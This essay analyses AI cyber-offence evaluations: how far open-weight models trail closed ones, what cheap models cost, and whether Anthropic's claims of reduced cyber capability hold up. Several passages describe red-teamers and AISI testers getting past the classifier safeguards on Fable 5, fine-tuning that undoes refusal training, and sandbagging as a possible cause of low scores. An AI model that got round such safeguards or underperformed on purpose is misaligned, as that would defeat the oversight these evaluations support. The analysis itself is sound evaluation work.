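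An attack is also a series of steps that must all succeed, so a general improvement in a model can raise its success rate sharply or not at all. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A model that manages each step 80% of the time completes the attack in 0.8^10, or 11%, of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes 35%, about three times as many. But if the model can never do one of the steps, its success rate stays at zero however much it improves on the other nine. Sonnet 5's results fit the second case, since it ties with Opus 4.8 on some office work but has never completed an exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test.

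The releases that followed in September are evidence that such a gap needn't last, since a cheaper model caught up in both general ability and cyber offence three weeks after the more expensive one came out. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that it costs 60% less. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

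Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. It has the same price per token as Sonnet 5, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that it usually needs far fewer tokens and costs up to 30% less per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Constantin notes that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at its highest effort setting and costs twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5. The two have similar ratings for professional work on GDPval-AA (1844 and 1846), although Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 clearly stronger at open-ended work that needs sustained judgement.

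Anthropic no longer describes its newest Sonnet as weak at cyber tasks and considers Sonnet 5.5 comparable to Opus 5, which produced full exploits in about half of its Firefox trials. Sonnet 5.5 is still behind the strongest models, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. But the Sonnet tier went from no full exploits to the level of Opus 5 in 90 days, at the same price. The comparison alone doesn't show whether general improvement was enough or whether Sonnet 5.5 also had security training.

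Anthropic responded by giving Sonnet 5.5 the kind of cyber safeguards it had previously kept for its most capable models. When a customer makes a higher-risk cyber request, the system visibly passes it to Sonnet 5, an older model that is less capable at cyber tasks.

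## How far open-weight and low-cost models trail on cyber tests

A developer can pass risky requests to a weaker model only while it runs the service itself. Once it publishes a model's weights, the files that hold its parameters, it can no longer monitor use, ban an attacker, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research that needs access to the files as benefits of open weights. But an open release is permanent, so AISI measures how long open-weight models take to match the cyber skill of the best closed ones. During that time, defenders can use the closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help without safeguards.

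### Measuring a lag in months

Testers run an open model and a series of closed models on the same tasks, find the earlier closed model that scored about as well, and compare release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model with the same score

In an invented example, the best closed models score 40% in November, 55% in February and 80% in April. An open model that comes out in June and scores 55% has a lag of four months. If it scores 50% instead, the lag is five months, because a straight line between the November and February scores reaches 50% in January. Neither lag is a forecast of when an open model will reach 80%.

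The closed model in the comparison has to be one of the best of its time. Otherwise, an open model that matched a weak closed model released a month earlier would appear to have almost no lag.

Each month of lag also means a larger gap in ability when the leading models improve faster. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, a model 8 months behind has half the leader's horizon. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a model 4.7 months behind has half. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably six months behind the closed models overall. He considers this a shorter lag than before, but thinks each month now brings more progress.

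### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten at "The Last Ones", the simulated company network.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
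| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open models released from January to September 2025. DeepSeek trailed by more than 7 months on the cyber range, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

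An evaluation by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is consistent with a longer lag in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench. Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, scored 66.7% and 46.9%.

The lag on narrow tasks doesn't seem to depend on the low token limit. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million and used all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but refusals had little effect on the results.

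Both models lagged further behind on the range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) connects the wider gap with the idea that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few ranges.

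### CAISI's longer estimate for DeepSeek

CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about 8 months behind the best American models. This figure covers five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing, which gives every model one ability score and every task a difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so

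chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ability score of 800, so it should solve half of the tasks with a difficulty of 800. Opus 4.6, at 999, should solve 76% of them, and GPT-5.5, at 1,260, should solve 93%. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The two institutes disagree less than their estimates of 5 months (AISI) and 8 months (CAISI) suggest. AISI counts from the release of Opus 4.5, and CAISI from that of GPT-5, which came out more than three months earlier. Clark reports that DeepSeek's model fell between the two on AISI's narrow tasks. When leading models come out months apart, a small difference in score can add months to the estimated lag.

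DeepSeek's own results are the main challenge to CAISI's figure. They put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results partly agree. On all five mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek's model came within a point of Opus 4.6 or beat it. It fell far behind on three others:

| CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |
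| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 32% | 46% |

The 8-month figure therefore depends heavily on a few tests, and the tasks in the first two are not public. The cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to fill in the results for the rest.

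CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also kept tasks private, which guards against training on them, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to rule out errors in its own setup. These steps address a charge of bias well, but they don't settle how much each field should count. CAISI weights all five fields equally, so a model with good mathematics and poor cyber skills can get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI says it chose a single ability score because it is simple and predicts results well, and it has promised a fuller account of the method. AISI's estimate is more relevant for cyber alone.

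### What the cheaper models cost

At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

AISI also compared the cost of pairs of models on narrow tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less.

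Open weights explain only part of this saving. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model with a similar ability score (749) and the same 32% on the capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Much of the saving that AISI measured comes from replacing a flagship model with a cheaper one, and small closed models offer that too, with the developer's safeguards in place.

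### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, and neither did Sonnet 5, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11.

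The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyber requests, so text collected from Fable would contain little exploit work. But a model with too little security training of any kind would show the same pattern, so the scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

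The gap in network attacks soon narrowed. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three ranges that were better defended than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the figures:

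| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Doing Life", a hardened company network | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| "Doing Life Advanced", where the attacker starts outside the network | 1 of 10 completed | none completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| "Zero Energy", with no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. Kimi K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful run cost about $42.

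With so few attempts, "comparable" means only that AISI found no clear difference. Three completions in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. The token budget may also matter. No model had completed "Doing Life" by July, but in the later tests AISI allowed 200 million tokens per attempt, twice its usual limit.

AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The lag is about six and a half months if the right comparison is Mythos Preview, which was released in April and had got as far as Mythos 5 on "Doing Life" by July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had made a similar claim, saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

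Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, so open models' lag could have grown. If they had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach its level. On these cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro took about half that time. Kimi may still be further behind on exploits, which account for much of Epoch AI's index and which AISI did not test in December.

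Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had about seven months between getting Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open model. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. The strongest closed models can now also solve "Zero Energy", and Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's strongest closed models during 2027.

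### Repeating Mythos's discoveries with cheaper models

Ranges and exploit tests are weak evidence of how well a model finds unknown flaws, and several people have tried to repeat Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheaper models. The best-known attempt came from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully and another came close.

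Giving a model the right piece of code removes most of the search. A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would also have scored eight out of eight. Fort later ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. At that rate, a model checking 300 sound functions would produce 200 false reports along with the real one. Fort says his test doesn't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves. He argues that the software around a model can do the searching and filtering.

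The prompts helped too. An essay by a security tester, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, points out that the OpenBSD prompt mentioned the behaviour behind the flaw. It also describes a stricter test by the security company Semgrep, which gave models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and asked them only to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function.

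*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a test on the blog "I've done some things", used nine flaws that Mythos had found and that several other models could recognise when told where to look and what to look for. The other models did much worse when given only the file, with one run per flaw. GPT-5.5 found four, as did Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which got some extra attempts because of crashes. The test still favours the cheaper models because it left out any flaw they could not recognise when shown it.

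AISLE responded to the objection about search by building a scanner that goes through code file by file. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE has not claimed the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

An outsider, clearbluejar, then tested the scanner on a larger search in *System Over Model, Tested*, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both found the FreeBSD flaw when they scanned only the file that contained it, but both missed it at first when they scanned about 50 files. Gemma 4 produced 30 reports in that search, only one of which described a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the step at which each model had failed, Gemma 4 found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs and the other model kept it in 11 of 14, so the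 misses were partly bad luck. False reports remained a problem, though an extra check by the same model cut Gemma 4's 30 reports to 5. In separate runs, that check never discarded the FreeBSD flaw.

The whole experiment cost about $12 and showed that a cheap model with a good harness can find at least one of the simpler flaws that Mythos found. But the search covered only one small part of the system, and clearbluejar knew the flaw was there. The evidence for Mythos's advantage on unfamiliar code is also limited. According to the essay, the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and judged it substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it had the source code. None of these tests gave Mythos and a cheap model the same large program, the same budget and an equally good harness.

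### Training after release

Tests of an open-weight model as released show only the minimum that people could later do with it, because anyone with the files can train it further. AISI warns that further training can often easily undo refusal training. It can also restore skills the developer suppressed or build ones it left undeveloped. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can add to an existing model in three months, although few attackers could afford training on that scale.

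For this reason, some developers train a version of their model for the dangerous skill and test it before they publish the weights. Maier reports that Moonshot instead removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and compared the result with a version trained on the full data. That comparison measures the effect of the removal at release, but not how much ability the model would regain if someone with the weights trained it on such material.

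## Claims of reduced capability checked against published results

Moonshot could compare two versions of one model, but outsiders usually have to check a release claim by comparing different models, which differ in much more than their cyber training. Anthropic made four claims of limited cyber ability between April and July 2026, for Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from runs with the safeguards off.

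### Sonnet 5 on the four cyber tests

The last column of this table gives the share of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 closed. The formula is the same as in the earlier comparison of general skills.

| Test and measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: mean flags out of 16, with keep-trying messages | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 | 45% |
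| ExploitBench: full exploits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 132 | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any grade above zero | 31.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 80.0% | 77% |
| OSS-Fuzz: best grade, and targets reaching it | 0.6 (1) | 0.8 (2) | 0.6 (1) | 1.0 (13) | not meaningful |
| CyberGym: intended flaw reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% | 78.1% | 83.8% | fell by 12.5 points |
| CyberGym: any crash | 79.3% | 65.4% | 95.7% | 99.4% | fell by 13.9 points |
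| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 8.8% | 13.2% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 7% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 88.4% | 0% |

Anthropic's announcement describes Sonnet 5 as having "a much lower ability" at cyber tasks than the current Opus models. The Firefox and CyberGym results support this well, but ExploitBench shows a moderate gap, and Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 only "slightly less capable" than Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. The announcement's only cyber chart shows the Firefox results, where the gap is widest. A customer who read only the announcement would probably think Sonnet 5 was further behind than the four tests together suggest.

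Another result appeared less than four weeks later, when Anthropic released Opus 5. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, Sonnet 5 succeeded 3.3% of the time and Opus 4.8 24.4%. Anthropic ran only nine challenges, but a sevenfold difference is good support for "much lower".

Opus 4.8 scored above zero on a larger share of OSS-Fuzz targets than Sonnet 5, a comparison based on hundreds of successes. Sonnet 5's best grade was higher, but this is weak evidence of greater capability because Sonnet 5 reached 0.8 on only two of about 830 targets and Opus 4.8 reached 0.6 on one. Counts that small could easily change in a second run.

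The last column is also relevant to the tension between Anthropic's two claims about Sonnet 5. On SWE-bench Pro and Toolathlon, which test ordinary coding and office work, Sonnet 5 closed 46% and 47% of the gap to Opus 4.8. It closed a similar share on ExploitBench (45%) and a much larger one on OSS-Fuzz (77%). Its cyber skill clearly lagged behind its general skill only on Firefox and CyberGym. For a model of its general ability, Sonnet 5 is weak at some cyber tasks and about average at others.

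Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 is somewhat stronger than Sonnet 4.6. Its announcement bases this on partial successes in the Firefox test, which Sonnet 5 achieved in 33 of 250 trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 22. Even if every trial were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz are better evidence that Sonnet 5 improved, although some of the OSS-Fuzz results come from an older harness. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on CyberGym. Anthropic reports this drop openly but omits it from its summary that Sonnet 5 is "generally stronger".

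ExploitBench is not enough on its own to show reduced capability, because a capable model can get a low average on it. Anthropic lists an ExploitBench average of 4.44 flags for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, barely more than Sonnet 5's 4.18. Yet GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks on ExploitGym, against 157 for Mythos Preview, and roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. Refusals, OpenAI's safeguards or an unsuitable harness may have lowered GPT-5.5's ExploitBench average.

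### What zero exploits in 250 trials shows

Sonnet 5 completed no exploit in 250 Firefox trials. A model that occasionally succeeds could also fail 250 times in a row by chance, so Sonnet 5's true success rate may be above zero.

If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

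upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For n = 250, the bound is 1.2%, because a higher true rate would produce 250 failures less than one time in twenty. The bound is approximately 3 ÷ n.

The trials aren't fully independent. Anthropic ran five trials from each of 50 crash categories, and attempts that start from the same crash may all fail for the same reason. Agents could also switch to a better flaw, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successes on this test used the same two flaws.

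| What counts as one independent trial | n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 250 | 1.2% |
| Each crash category | 50 | 5.8% |
| Each of the two flaws that Mythos Preview relied on | 2 | 78% |

These bounds apply to different questions. If Anthropic ran the same test again, Sonnet 5 would probably succeed in fewer than 1.2% of trials. For new crash categories of the same kind, 5.8% is the safer bound. The 78% bound applies if the test in effect measures only whether a model can exploit two good flaws, because failing on two is very weak evidence about a third. That bound is too pessimistic, since Mythos Preview completed a few exploits even without those two flaws. But it does mean that another thousand runs on the same 50 categories would reveal little about how Sonnet 5 would do on other software.

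ExploitBench has the same problem. The earlier bound of 0.7% assumes that all 410 runs are independent, but they cover only 41 flaws. Counting each flaw once raises the bound to 7%.

Sonnet 5's zero successes are much more informative when compared with Opus 4.8's results. Opus 4.8 completed an exploit in 22 of its 250 Firefox trials, or 8.8%. If Sonnet 5 had the same success rate, the chance of 250 failures would be about one in ten billion. Even if only the 50 categories are treated as independent, the chance is about 1%. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 is weaker than Opus 4.8 at this task is therefore well supported under either assumption.

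Sonnet 5 reached partial success less often than Opus 4.8, and it also seems to be worse at turning partial success into a full exploit. Opus 4.8 had at least partial success in 172 trials and turned 22 of those, about 13%, into full exploits. Sonnet 5 had 33 partial successes and no full exploits. At Opus 4.8's rate, about four of the 33 should have become full exploits, and the chance of none is about 1%. The true chance is probably higher, because many of the 33 may involve the same few flaws.

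A patient attacker might still succeed occasionally. At a success rate of 1.2%, 100 attempts would give a 70% chance of at least one working exploit. The true rate may be zero, in which case extra attempts would never help, but 250 trials are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 0.5%.

### Other explanations for Sonnet 5's low scores

Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cyber tasks, which could explain why it is behind Mythos 5. The lack of training doesn't easily explain why Sonnet 5 fell below Sonnet 4.6 on CyberGym. It would do so only if Sonnet 4.6 had cyber training that Sonnet 5 lacked, and Anthropic does not compare the two models' training when it presents the cyber results.

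Refusals are an obvious alternative. Anthropic tested how its models respond to cyber requests in Claude Code, using 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate ones, each run ten times:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests carried out | CyberGym flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 65.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 52.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 78.1% |
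| Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% | 83.1% |

The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 suggests that caution lowered Sonnet 5's CyberGym score, but a general tendency to refuse is not enough to produce a low score. Mythos Preview was stricter than Sonnet 5 with both kinds of request and still reproduced 83.1% of the flaws. Refusals could still be the cause if something in CyberGym's instructions triggers them in Sonnet 5 in particular, which only the transcripts could show.

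Another possible explanation for the cyber scores is a problem in training, since Anthropic said it had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy. Anthropic said this about a test of factual recall, on which Sonnet 5 had the lowest share of correct answers among the models compared (46.9%), and didn't apply it to the cyber scores. A fault that damaged the model broadly should have lowered its coding scores too, but Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on every coding test in the earlier comparison.

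A narrower kind of damage is possible, in which Sonnet 5 gives up too readily or gets stuck in indecision. That would lower its CyberGym score without any loss of security knowledge. On the recall test, it declined to answer 26.6% of the questions, more than any other model compared. On a test of social bias, it often answered that something could not be determined when the text plainly gave the answer, and its accuracy on such questions was 72.4%, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found long loops of indecision in the model's reasoning during training. The link to CyberGym is speculation, but Anthropic could test it by counting the attempts in which Sonnet 5 never submitted an input.

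Turn limits, the harness and sandbagging could also have lowered the scores. The cause matters to anyone who treats the low scores as a safety margin, because attackers may get past refusals and a training fault may be gone in the next version. It hardly matters to a customer who only wants to know how Sonnet 5 performs as sold.

### Opus 4.7 and the missing comparison model

Anthropic made a stronger claim when it released Opus 4.7, writing that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's and that it had experimented with reducing them "differentially" during training.

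That would be true even if the experiment had failed. The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't show that the experiment worked, because Anthropic also describes Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable, and a less capable model should do worse on cyber tests even without an attempt to reduce its cyber capabilities. The Decoder claimed in a heading that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", although the text below it correctly describes an experimental attempt.

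The word "differentially" makes the claim hard to check. To measure a loss of cyber skill beyond any loss of general skill, a tester needs a version of Opus 4.7 without the treatment:

differential reduction = (cyber score without treatment − cyber score with treatment) − (general score without treatment − general score with treatment)

Only the scores with treatment are public, so they can't show how much capability the treatment removed. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* gives a CyberGym score of 73.1% for Opus 4.7, taken from a chart OpenAI published in May. The treatment had almost no effect if the untreated version would have scored 74%, but it removed about 12 points if that version would have scored 85%.

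Without an untreated version of the same model for comparison, a tester could try to forecast the score from the model's general ability, but the forecast can be far off. Sonnet 5 closed 46% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. If its CyberGym score had risen in proportion from Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%, it would have been 65.2 + 0.46 × 12.9, or about 71%. It actually scored 52.7%, about 18 points lower, and Anthropic claims no deliberate reduction for Sonnet 5. Since a forecast can be 18 points too high for an untreated model, a 10-point shortfall in a treated model doesn't prove that the treatment reduced its capability.

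A forecast based on many models and several general tests would be more precise. But it would have to exclude models that were given special cyber training or had their cyber capability deliberately reduced, and developers seldom disclose enough to identify them. The scores would also have to come from the same harness.

On the available figures, Opus 4.7 performs as one would expect of an ordinary Opus model from April 2026. It reproduced more of the CyberGym flaws than Sonnet 4.6 (65.2%) and fewer than Opus 4.8 (78.1%), which Anthropic released on 28 May. A large reduction in capability would probably have lowered its score more visibly, but CyberGym tests only the first stage of an exploit and would miss a reduction aimed at later stages.

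A developer may not need to train a second full model to produce a twin. If the treatment came late in training, the developer could continue from an earlier checkpoint and leave the treatment out. If the treatment was data filtering from the start, a pair of smaller models would at least show whether the method works. Moonshot made this kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a large company can afford it.

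OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 81.9% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to a chart reproduced by SoftwareReviews. OpenAI illustrated the difference between the versions with examples of requests that each would accept or refuse. The nearly identical scores suggest that the models differ mainly in which requests they accept, although the test is close to saturated and could miss a real difference in skill.

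### Opus 5: no cyber training, but strong results

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and again said it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity. It also said Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any grade above zero | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
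| OSS-Fuzz: targets at the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: mean flags, with keep-trying messages | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz results support the claim about finding flaws. Anthropic says the Firefox results do too, but that test gives the agent a set of crashes to start from. A high rate of partial success on it shows that Opus 5 can pick out a usable flaw and begin to exploit it, which is different from finding one in unfamiliar code.

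The Firefox test is better evidence of the weakness in exploitation. Opus 5 turned 131 of its 218 partial successes (60%) into full exploits. Mythos 5 did so in 221 of 225 cases (98%), and Opus 4.8 in only 13%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reached partial success about equally often, so nearly all of the difference between them is in how often they went on to complete the exploit.

The claim that Opus 5 is "substantially behind" Mythos 5 is harder to defend on ExploitBench. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that the counts of full exploits combine runs with and without keep-trying messages, which was unclear in the Sonnet 5 card. Opus 5 produced full exploits in 24% of runs, three-quarters of the 32% rate for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The difference at the top grade of OSS-Fuzz is proportionally larger, but it comes from only 17 successes, and chance alone would split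 them at least as unevenly about 5% of the time.

The comparison with Opus 4.8, which came out eight weeks earlier, is more surprising. Full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. Even if cyber skill is only a by-product of general skill, the rise could be this steep, because a moderate improvement at the hardest stage of an exploit can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Anthropic had already described such steps on ExploitBench. Every model it tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside V8's heap sandbox, and escaping from the sandbox was the next obstacle.

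Opus 5 may also have picked up some security knowledge during training that Anthropic did not plan to teach it. Its training data includes text generated by other models, and Anthropic does not say which models wrote it or what it covers. If some of that text came from a model with strong cyber skills, Opus 5 could have learned from it. The scores can't be used to distinguish this from general improvement.

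SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the weaker exploit results as deliberate, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic deliberately left out cyber training, but it does not claim to have aimed for a particular exploit score, and it could hardly have predicted one from the Opus 4.8 results.

The Opus 5 card also contains an error that makes the improvement look larger. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but in the cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, 38.5% is its failure rate and 61.5% is its success rate. Opus 5 therefore improved by 18 percentage points, although the figures in its own card imply 41.

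The models rank differently in AISI's tests on simulated networks than in the exploit tests. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for Mythos 5. On "Doing Life", its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, the furthest of any model at the time, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. On "Cooling Tower", its average was better than Mythos 5's and worse than Mythos Preview's. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they have access.

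An attack on such a network relies mostly on known weaknesses, reused passwords and good planning, so a strong general agent can do well without being an expert at writing exploits. The lack of cyber training therefore gave little protection against this kind of attack.

Anthropic did not rely on it either. It gave Opus 5 roughly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic argues that people with source code are more often defenders, and it still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. This argument is reasonable, but attackers can read open-source code too, and finding vulnerabilities in source code is the cyber skill at which Opus 5 comes closest to Mythos 5.

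### Fable 5: a strong model behind a filter

Anthropic claims that Fable 5 users don't get the cyber skills of Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, so the claim depends on classifiers that detect cyber requests, not on a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps send any request the classifiers catch to Opus 4.8. The API blocks the request unless the developer has set up a replacement model.

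Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more uplift than Opus 4.8, so it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The main evidence is a run of ExploitBench with the safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts and missed the other three (0.7%).

The claim also assumes that a flagged attempt does no better than one by Opus 4.8 alone. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, to flag an attempt. Until then the attempt ran on the stronger Mythos 5 weights, and if Opus 4.8 continues from the same conversation, it starts with whatever progress had been made. The effect may be small, since 27 turns is a small part of a long exploit. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing Fable 5's average number of flags with the replacement model in place.

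The requests in ExploitBench are also undisguised, so Anthropic tested the safeguards against people trying to defeat them. By 5 June, participants in a public contest had made about 100,000 attempts to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two ways to complete a single task and none that worked across tasks. AISI had more success against Fable 5 itself. Its testers got the model to answer individual questions about attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. AISI's results were interim because its tests were still going on at release.

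If a safeguard fails, the consequences depend on the model behind it. Someone who got past Sonnet 5's classifiers would have a model that has never completed an exploit in Anthropic's Firefox or ExploitBench tests. The model behind Fable 5's classifiers completed 221 exploits in 250 Firefox trials. The two products may look equally harmless in ordinary use, but the claim about Fable 5 depends entirely on its classifiers.

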